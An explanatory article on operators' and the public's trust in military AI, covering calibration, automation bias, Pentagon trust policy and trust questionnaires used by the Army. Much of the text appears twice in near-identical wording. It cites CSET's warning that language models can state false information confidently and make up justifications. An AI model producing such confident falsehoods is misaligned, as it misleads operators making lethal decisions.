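# Trust in military AI among operators and the public: how it is measured, what shapes it and how it is built

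## What trust in a military AI system means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in imagery, sort intelligence, recommend targets and draft plans. In many of these uses a person still makes the decision, so the software's value depends on how that person uses its output. Research on trust in military AI examines when people depend on such systems, when they should, and how designers, testers and trainers can help people depend on them when they should and not otherwise. Related research covers public opinion of military AI.

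In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst is watching drone video of a road. Software marks a covered truck as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 90 per cent, and recommends it as a target. The truck will reach a town in about four minutes, and a strike there would endanger many more people. The analyst can pass the recommendation to the commander, spend the time checking it against another source, or reject it.

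Real systems do similar work. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, started its Maven project in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* as the department's flagship AI platform for command and control. Vincent also reports that its use has surged across the military in 2026.

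Trust is the analyst's willingness to depend on the software when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the analyst then does with the recommendation, whether following, checking or rejecting it. Trustworthiness is a property of the software, and depends on how often and how predictably it is right about vehicles like this one in this terrain and light.

An operator's trust in a system can differ from their use of it. An analyst with serious doubts may still pass the recommendation on because four minutes is too little time to check it. Another may trust the software but ignore it because opening the right window takes longer than looking at the truck. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that military researchers still cite, explains this with a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude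 shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The review places trust at the attitude stage and defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill affect the later stages. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from a log of accepted recommendations, or use a questionnaire about trust to predict what people will do under fire.

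Other researchers define trust as the intention that follows the attitude. Wisniewski et al. illustrate the difference with a car's navigation system. The attitude is the driver's view that the system will probably get them there on time, and the intention is their willingness to take the route it suggests. The definition used here covers both, since they are states of mind rather than acts.

### Calibrated trust

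Trust in a system can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, meaning reliance the system does not merit. Below it is distrust, which leads to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them. Pentagon documents also use the term "justified confidence" for much the same idea.

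A person whose trust is well calibrated on average can still misjudge particular cases, so Lee and See add two terms. Resolution describes how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the software's accuracy drops sharply in fog and the analyst's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity describes whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. Suppose 95 per cent of the software's vehicle alerts are correct in open country and 55 per cent in towns, and half its alerts come from each. An analyst who gives every alert a 75 per cent chance of being correct matches the overall average, but trusts the software too little in open country and far too much in towns.

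People who are generally suspicious of automation are not necessarily better at catching its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored people on their general complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent. To explain this unexpected result, Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to how capable the automation is, though they offer this as a possibility for further study. A single surprising result is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that the operator who trusts least is the safest.

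What should trust rest on? Lee and See name three bases, which they take from earlier work by Lee and Moray.

- **Performance** is what the system does: its record, its reliability and its ability at the task in hand. For the analyst, this is how often past launcher alerts turned out to be launchers.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An analyst who knows that the software judges mostly by outline will be wary of a truck under a tarpaulin.
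- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Software meant to draw an analyst's eye to unusual activity may do that well and still be a weak basis for nominating targets.

People also infer one basis of trust from another. A long run of correct alerts suggests that the method is sound, and knowing what the designers intended suggests where the system should perform well. Lee and See draw on research into trust between people to argue that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. For a military user, this difference matters most when conditions change, because an analyst who knows only the system's hit rate has little basis for judging whether it still works once the enemy changes its camouflage.

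The review is more than twenty years old, and its examples come from autopilots, ships and factories. Process is the basis for trust that applies least well to newer systems. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, contrasts rule-based AI, which is precise and explainable, with neural networks, which can find patterns without clear rules but are less explainable. Much current target recognition uses neural networks. Its users can still learn where it fails, but they can seldom follow how it reached a particular answer.

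### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst reports a truck that the system marked as a launcher, but the truck is carrying furniture. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, the analyst misses a real launcher that the system didn't mark, because he or she has got used to watching for marks instead of the road.

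Lee and See give a maritime example close to the second form. An automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide. Lee and See's closest example comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit, which cost the mills money.

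Either error by the analyst can kill. Accepting a false identification can lead to a strike on civilians or friendly troops, while rejecting a true one can leave a launcher free to fire. Aversion can also harm civilians, for instance when the software correctly flags a building as a clinic and the analyst, tired of false alarms, dismisses the warning. Checking every output takes time, so it doesn't solve the problem either. Telling users to be more sceptical, or less, is therefore not enough to make such a system safe. Researchers run experiments on reliance to find out which error military users make more often, and in what conditions.

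Some conditions encourage over-reliance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that biases such as automation bias may matter most in stressful situations, and that whole organisations can rely on decision software because it seems easy to use. It singles out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because their output can include confidently worded false information and made-up justifications, which can make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

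### Which systems, and whose trust

The software in the analyst's case is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. The user decides whether to trust each recommendation and can adjust after a bad one. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, so a commander decides once, before release, whether to rely on everything the weapon will then do.

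Much of the survey research on public attitudes concerns fully autonomous weapons, while much current military use is decision support. Balis and O'Neill observe that decision support seems less threatening to the public than "killer robots", so findings about one may not hold for the other. The difference between them can also be small in practice. An analyst who approves a recommendation every few seconds formally controls each decision but has little chance to exercise judgement.

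Balis and O'Neill start from the premise that armed forces will adopt AI effectively in their decision-making only if operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all trust it. Each group depends on something different. The operator depends on a particular output. The commander, who may never use the software, depends on the operator and the system together, and on whoever tested them. A minister or president depends on the commander's account and the institution behind that account. Members of the public mostly depend on the institution alone.

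Trust at these removes is indirect but can still be rational. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation the profession requires. A commander can trust a system in the same way if its testing and certification are trustworthy. Balis and O'Neill accordingly ask for trust in the AI's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and in the organisation around it. They consider trust in the organisation the hardest and probably the most important. They base this ranking on the literature and on interviews with experts and users, so it is a considered opinion rather than a measurement.

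### "Warfighter trust" as Pentagon policy

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces official American concern with "warfighter" trust (the Pentagon's word for its fighting personnel) to reports by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, in 2012 and 2016. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for putting them into practice, including warfighter trust. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 spelled out the tenets and, by GAO's count, attached 64 lines of effort to them.

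The trust tenet, as Mezzacappa and colleagues quote it, promises education and training, along with a framework for testing and verifying systems. The framework is to include real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Its stated aim is "trusted and trustworthy AI capabilities". Pairing the two terms makes sense, because training and confidence measures affect how much users trust a system, while testing and monitoring help establish whether it deserves that trust. In 2023 the Pentagon also set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation.

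It is not clear whether the tenet is still in force. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which neither mentions nor rescinds the 2022 Pathway. Its passage on "Responsible AI" does not address user trust, but calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memorandum orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new directives. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the blockers; the memorandum does not list it as one, although it clearly moves in that direction.

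Nine months later GAO still described the Pathway as the document that assigns responsible-AI duties across the department, which suggests that the tenet still stands. But it was never a strong rule. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, as saying that the tenets are in "a memo", not a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. But four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which is one of the commitments in the trust tenet. The division that supports this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts as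 of February.

The office in charge, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has also since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order in September 2026 that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". The head of the office said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. Vincent found in November that the office's website no longer listed any officials below the top two, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. So the aim of warfighter trust is still written down, but there are few people to carry it out and less public information about who they are. The current testing rules are separate from the tenets and bind programmes more tightly.

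### The objection to "building trust"

Some critics think trust is the wrong word. Balis and O'Neill report the argument that trust in the full sense presumes a trustee with intentions or moral agency, which present AI lacks. They cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson for the stronger view that nobody needs to trust an AI at all, because engineers can build it so that humans answer for its failures. Balis and O'Neill themselves use the word in a reduced sense, to mean positive expectations about how the system will behave, with no assumption about its motives. This definition addresses the objection to the word, but Bryson's point about accountability still applies, because an analyst's well-founded trust does not determine who answers for a wrong strike.

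A more practical objection is that if trust is an attitude, an organisation can "build trust" through persuasion without improving the system. Lee and See cite research in which software worded forcefully ("You should definitely do this") appealed to dominant users and gentler wording appealed to submissive ones, though neither wording makes the advice more accurate. CSET warns that confident-sounding language models can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The Pentagon also has a motive to raise trust. According to GAO's summary of the 2022 Pathway, responsible AI fosters trust in order to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption, but some of that hesitancy may be well founded.

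The usual reply is that the goal is calibration, which means matching trust to the system's real ability. Persuading people to trust a system more than its ability warrants is a failure by that standard. A programme that aims at calibrated trust should count it as a success when soldiers learn to trust a poor system less. I find no flaw in this as a statement of the goal.

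## What trust in a military AI system means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in imagery, sort intelligence, recommend targets and draft plans. A person still makes the decision in many of these uses, so the software's value depends on what that person does with its output. Researchers who study trust in military AI examine when people depend on such systems, when they should, and how designers, testers and trainers can narrow the gap between the two. Researchers also study how much confidence the public has in the military's use of AI.

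In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst is watching drone video of a road. Software labels a covered truck as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 90 per cent, and recommends it as a target. The truck will reach a town in about four minutes, and a strike there would endanger many more people. The analyst can pass the recommendation to the commander, use the remaining time to check it against another source, or reject it.

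One real system that does similar work is Maven, which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also named the Department of War since September 2025) started in 2017. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. It is one of 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control and reports that its adoption has surged in 2026.

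The analyst's trust is a willingness to depend on the software when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the analyst then does, whether that is following the recommendation, checking it or rejecting it. Trustworthiness is a property of the software and depends on how often, and how predictably, it is right about vehicles like this one in this terrain and light.

Operators don't always use a system in line with how much they trust it. An analyst with serious doubts about a recommendation may still pass it on because they have only four minutes and no time to check. Another may trust the software but ignore it because opening the right window takes longer than looking at the truck themselves. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that military researchers still cite, explains this with a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape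 an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill also influence behaviour. It is therefore hard to infer trust from a log of accepted recommendations, or to predict from a trust questionnaire what people will do under fire.

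Other researchers define trust as an intention, which comes after the attitude. Wisniewski et al. illustrate the difference with a car's navigation system. The attitude is the driver's view that the system will probably get them there on time, and the intention is the driver's willingness to take the route it suggests. The definition used here covers both, since both are states of mind rather than acts.

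### Calibrated trust

A person can trust a system too much as well as too little. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, meaning reliance that the system does not merit. When trust falls short of that capability, the resulting distrust leads to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them. Pentagon documents also use the term "justified confidence" for much the same idea.

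A person whose trust is well calibrated on average can still misjudge particular cases, so Lee and See add two terms. Resolution describes how closely trust follows differences in capability. If the software's accuracy drops sharply in fog and the analyst's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity describes whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. Suppose the software is right about 95 of every 100 vehicles it flags in open country and 55 of every 100 in towns, and half its alerts come from each, so that it is right 75 per cent of the time overall. An analyst who gives every alert a 75 per cent chance of being correct matches the average but trusts the software too little in open country and too much in towns.

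The operators who trust automation least may not be the safest. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored people on their general complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may adjust better to how capable the automation is. This is a single surprising result, so it is only weak evidence.

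Lee and See describe three bases for trust, taken from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and ability at the task. For the analyst, this is how often past launcher alerts were correct. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An analyst who knows that the software identifies launchers mostly by outline will be wary of its results for a truck under a tarpaulin. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether they intended its current use. Software built to flag unusual activity for an analyst may do that well but still be a weak basis for nominating targets.

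People also use one basis for trust to infer another, judging from a long run of correct alerts that the method is sound, or from the designers' intentions where the system should perform well. Drawing on research into trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. This matters most to military users when conditions change. For example, an analyst who knows only a system's hit rate has little basis for judging its alerts after the enemy changes its camouflage.

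The review is more than twenty years old, and its examples come from autopilots, ships and factories. Its account of process fits modern AI least well. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, contrasts rule-based AI, which is precise and explainable, with neural networks, which can recognise patterns without clear rules. Current target recognition relies largely on neural networks. Its users can still learn where it tends to fail, but they can seldom follow how it reached a particular answer.

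### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the analyst reports a truck carrying furniture because the system marked it as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when the analyst misses a real launcher that the system left unmarked, having fallen into the habit of watching for marks instead of watching the road.

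Lee and See describe what looks like an error of omission. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is the better guide. Lee and See's closest example comes from paper mills, where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them, though the losses in a mill are mostly financial.

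In the analyst's case, both errors can kill. Accepting a false identification can lead to a strike on civilians or friendly troops, and rejecting a true one can leave a launcher free to fire. Aversion can also harm civilians, for instance when the software correctly flags a building as a clinic and the analyst, tired of false alarms, dismisses the warning. Checking everything doesn't solve the problem, because each check takes time. Telling users to be more or less sceptical is therefore not enough to make such a system safe. Experiments on reliance test which error military users make more often, and in what conditions.

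Some conditions encourage over-reliance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that the output of decision software may trigger biases such as automation bias, especially under stress, and that whole organisations can rely too heavily on the software because it seems easy to use. CSET is particularly wary of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can present false information confidently, make up justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

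### Which systems, and whose trust

The software in the analyst's case is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The user of a decision-support system decides whether to trust it at every recommendation and can adjust after a bad one. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to decide before releasing it whether to depend on whatever it will then do.

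Much of the survey research on public attitudes concerns fully autonomous weapons, while much current military use of AI is decision support. Balis and O'Neill observe that decision support seems less threatening to the public than "killer robots", so findings about one may not hold for the other. The two can also be hard to separate in practice. An analyst who approves a recommendation every few seconds formally controls each decision but has little chance to exercise judgement.

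Balis and O'Neill assume that militaries will adopt AI effectively in decision-making only if operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all trust it. Each group relies on something different. The operator relies on a particular output. The commander, who may never use the software, relies on the operator and the system together, and on whoever tested them. A minister or president relies on the commander's account and the institution behind it. The public mostly has only the institution to rely on.

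Such indirect trust can still be rational. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. A commander can trust a system in the same way if its testing and certification deserve it. Balis and O'Neill therefore ask for trust in the AI's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and in the organisation around it. They consider trust in the organisation the hardest and arguably the most critical of the five. This ranking is a considered opinion based on the literature and interviews with experts and users, not a measurement.

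### "Warfighter trust" as Pentagon policy

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces official American concern with the trust of "warfighters" (the Pentagon's word for its fighting personnel) to reports by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, in 2012 and 2016. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for putting them into practice, including warfighter trust. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 spelled out the tenets and, by GAO's count, identified 64 lines of effort to carry them out.

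The trust tenet, as Mezzacappa and colleagues describe it, is a commitment to education and training and to a framework for testing and verifying systems, including real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Its stated aim is "trusted and trustworthy AI capabilities". Combining training with testing is sensible, because training affects how much users trust a system, while testing and monitoring show whether it deserves that trust. In 2023 the Pentagon also set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation.

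It is unclear whether the tenet is still in force. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum that neither names nor rescinds the 2022 Pathway. In its passage on "Responsible AI", Hegseth does not mention user trust. He calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Elsewhere he lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the blockers. The memorandum does not list it as one, though it clearly moves in that direction.

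Nine months later GAO still described the Pathway as assigning responsible-AI duties across the department, which suggests that the tenet still stands, but it was never a strong rule. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, points out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, although monitoring was one of the commitments in the trust tenet. As of February, the division that supports this work had filled three of its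 ten authorised posts.

The office in charge, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order in September 2026 that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The head of the office said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. Vincent found in November that its website no longer listed any officials below the top two, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. The aim of warfighter trust formally remains, but few people are left to carry it out and there is less public information about who they are.

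### The objection to "building trust"

Balis and O'Neill report that some critics think trust is the wrong word because it presumes a trustee with intentions or moral agency, which present AI lacks. They cite Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI governance, for the stronger view that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can design it for accountability and humans can answer for its failures. Balis and O'Neill use the word in a reduced sense, to mean positive expectations about how the system will behave, with no assumption about its motives. This definition answers the objection to the word, but Bryson's point about accountability still applies, because an analyst's trust in a system, even when well-founded, does not determine who answers for a wrong strike.

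A more practical objection is that organisations trying to "build trust" may turn to persuasion. If trust is an attitude, they can raise it without improving the system. Lee and See cite research suggesting that phrases such as "You should definitely do this" make software more appealing to dominant users and that gentler wording appeals to submissive ones, though neither makes the advice more accurate. Confident language models, which CSET warns about, can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. The Pentagon also has a motive to raise trust. According to GAO's summary of the 2022 Pathway, responsible AI fosters trust to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. Some of that hesitancy may be well founded.

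The usual reply is that the goal is calibration, which means matching soldiers' trust to a system's real ability. This includes teaching them to trust a poor system less, and it rules out persuading them to trust any system more than its ability warrants. The reply answers the objection in principle, but it works in practice only if someone knows how trustworthy the system is. Testing rules exist to establish this, though in war that knowledge is often limited. CSET points out that combat data are scarce, that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, and that some questions, such as what the enemy will do, have no certain answer.

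The answer also depends on what an organisation counts. Hegseth's strategy directs the department to treat adoption rates as a decisive variable, and to judge AI projects by how much people use them as well as by their effect on the mission. Usage figures measure reliance, and they rise just as fast when analysts accept bad recommendations as when they accept good ones.

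## How to measure an operator's trust

Researchers can study an operator's trust by asking the operator about it or by watching how the operator uses the system. Neither method can replace the other, because how much operators use a system may not match how much they trust it. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, a study for the Pentagon's office of operational testing, Porter and Fealing (2022) point out that people may rely on a machine because they are bored or the task is too strenuous to do alone, whether or not they trust the machine. They hold that measuring trust accurately requires a validated questionnaire.

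The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory puts more weight on behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) cites an earlier review in which Ranes and others judged behavioural measures the best in quality and the most suitable for aeromedical work. These measures include how often operators follow the automation's recommendations, hand over tasks they could do themselves or take back control, and how quickly they respond to an alert. Some researchers instead use physiological signals such as heart activity. Ranes and colleagues left these signals out of their measures of trust because the signals reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

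### Three questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues. Researchers usually cite the journal version, published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system".

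Jian and colleagues built the scale from students' judgments about the meanings of words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they related to trust, and suggested more. Another 120 students rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and 30 more rated the similarity of 30 words in pairs. The researchers grouped words that people considered similar and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes honesty, friendship and love. Nobody in these studies was operating a system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and asked for a proper test, in which experimenters would degrade a system and see whether people's ratings and their use of it fell together.

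By 2024 the scale had over 1,400 citations, but later assessments of it have been mixed. Experts for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue at George Mason University, check how each questionnaire was developed on 13 points, and they rated the Jian scale at 46 per cent. They found no test of reliability or validity reported in the original paper, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements and not just the individual words. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, which could make a system look more trusted than it is.

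Users of the scale usually reverse the negative items and add all the items into one total, because Jian and colleagues had found trust and distrust to be opposites. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, tested this on 503 completed forms from 91 people, who had worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in six Army experiments. The answers formed two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust. In one experiment with 20 participants, the trust items correlated with how reliable people thought the agent was in all four trials, while the distrust items did so in only one. Wright and colleagues advise reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. A single total can give the same score to a soldier who finds a system dependable but is wary of it and to one who is lukewarm on every item.

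Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which began as a 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Central Florida, measures trust in robots. Respondents estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will show each of 40 traits or behaviours. Some suit a battlefield, such as "Know the difference between friend and foe" and "Keep classified information secure". Others, such as "Friendly" and "Lifelike", would be hard to apply to target-recognition software. Schaefer narrowed down more than 150 candidate items with the help of subject experts and ran two experiments to validate the result. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) rates the scale at only 31 per cent, although it credits Schaefer with a validity test, which the Jian paper lacks. Schaefer also describes a 14-item short version, but the reviewers could find only 11 of the items.

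The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, has nine statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five concern performance ("The system performs consistently", "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds"). Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested it on a military-affiliated sample and a separate civilian one. In both, the answers divided into understanding and performance as intended, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. These results are good evidence that TOAST measures something close to trust, but they do not show that its scores predict what people will do.

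Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores respond to a system's quality. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings with the help of software called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 60 per cent for the rest. While participants could override Helper on each item, scores fell in the 60 per cent group and stayed about the same in the 90 per cent group, so they did respond to quality. Participants then had to choose, before each batch of four items, whether Helper or they would sort the whole batch, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points per error. In this second phase, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups.

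Final TOAST scores did not correlate (r = −0.03) with how participants' choices shifted as the penalties rose. Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of the penalties may have hidden a link. Their test was also indirect, since someone who relied heavily on Helper at every penalty level would show no shift. The stakes were low too, because the most anyone could win or lose in this phase was a 50-cent bonus.

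### Why high scores do not show good calibration

A score on one of these questionnaires does not show whether an operator's trust is deserved, because a 6 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular accuracy. If the analyst who uses the launcher-detection software gives it 6 out of 7, the score may be deserved if the software is right about 95 per cent of the vehicles it flags, but the same score suggests too much trust if it is right about only 55 per cent. Schaefer's percentages do not estimate how often the robot will be right either, because they average answers about friendliness, teamwork and malfunctions. TOAST's items on understanding record whether users believe they know the system's limits, and a confident user can be mistaken about them.

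It is more useful to ask an operator for a number. For example, an evaluator can ask an analyst how many of the next hundred alerts will be correct and compare the answer with the record. The evaluator should ask separately about open country and towns. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes a newer questionnaire from Arizona State University that asks respondents to rate a particular machine on a particular task. In a pilot, scores were higher and varied less where the researchers had designed the system to be more responsive. Some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, which can happen with any questionnaire.

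Even a good trust questionnaire may be a poor predictor of how operators use automation. Ranes and colleagues had 17 active-duty Army aviators, with nearly 2,200 flight hours on average, do four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, and it was about 70 per cent accurate in some trials and 90 per cent in others. They filled in the Jian questionnaire after each trial. Their scores did not predict how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt to use it. The kind of task and the workload were better predictors. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy, though five minutes may be too short to notice the difference. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use.

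Operators' trust ratings sometimes match their behaviour. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that soldiers in live-fire gunnery with armed robotic vehicles rated their trust as low to moderate and did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. Judging whether they were right to do so requires evidence of how well the automation worked, which their ratings and behaviour can't provide.

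### The US Army's programme at Picatinny

The Pentagon's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation exists partly because there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, a gap noted in Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (April 2024). The university's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center with the Pentagon's research and engineering office, with about $20 million in funding according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Department of Defense to Launch Pilot Center for Evaluating AI Trustworthiness*.

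An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the Center's work on armed robots and drones. Mezzacappa and colleagues there considered the existing questionnaires too general for weapons in battle. They also note that the data behind those questionnaires come mainly from civilians and from young service members with little field experience. They therefore collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events.

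| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Wargamed two missions without robots, then with the robots projected for 2030 and for 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled and took apart drones, watched live fire, heard explanations of failures | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After the simulation |
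| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night; 11 belonged to a platoon that operated an armed drone | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 worked with an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

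*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes a series of events, held through 2023 and 2024, in which each event informed later ones. For example, the researchers built the virtual environment with the terrain from the table-top exercise and added mistakes that operators and machines had made in the live exercises. A strength of the design is that the researchers questioned the same soldiers before and after training, which can separate the effects of training from those of field experience. Scores are harder to compare across events because the soldiers used different machines and the researchers kept adapting their methods.

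The laboratory wrote its new questionnaire with advice from a major and a sergeant first class whom it reached through West Point, the US military academy. It asked soldiers when they would prefer an AI system, when they would prefer a "battle buddy", and why. The questions covered actions that can get people killed, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, protecting a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false choices and short written replies.

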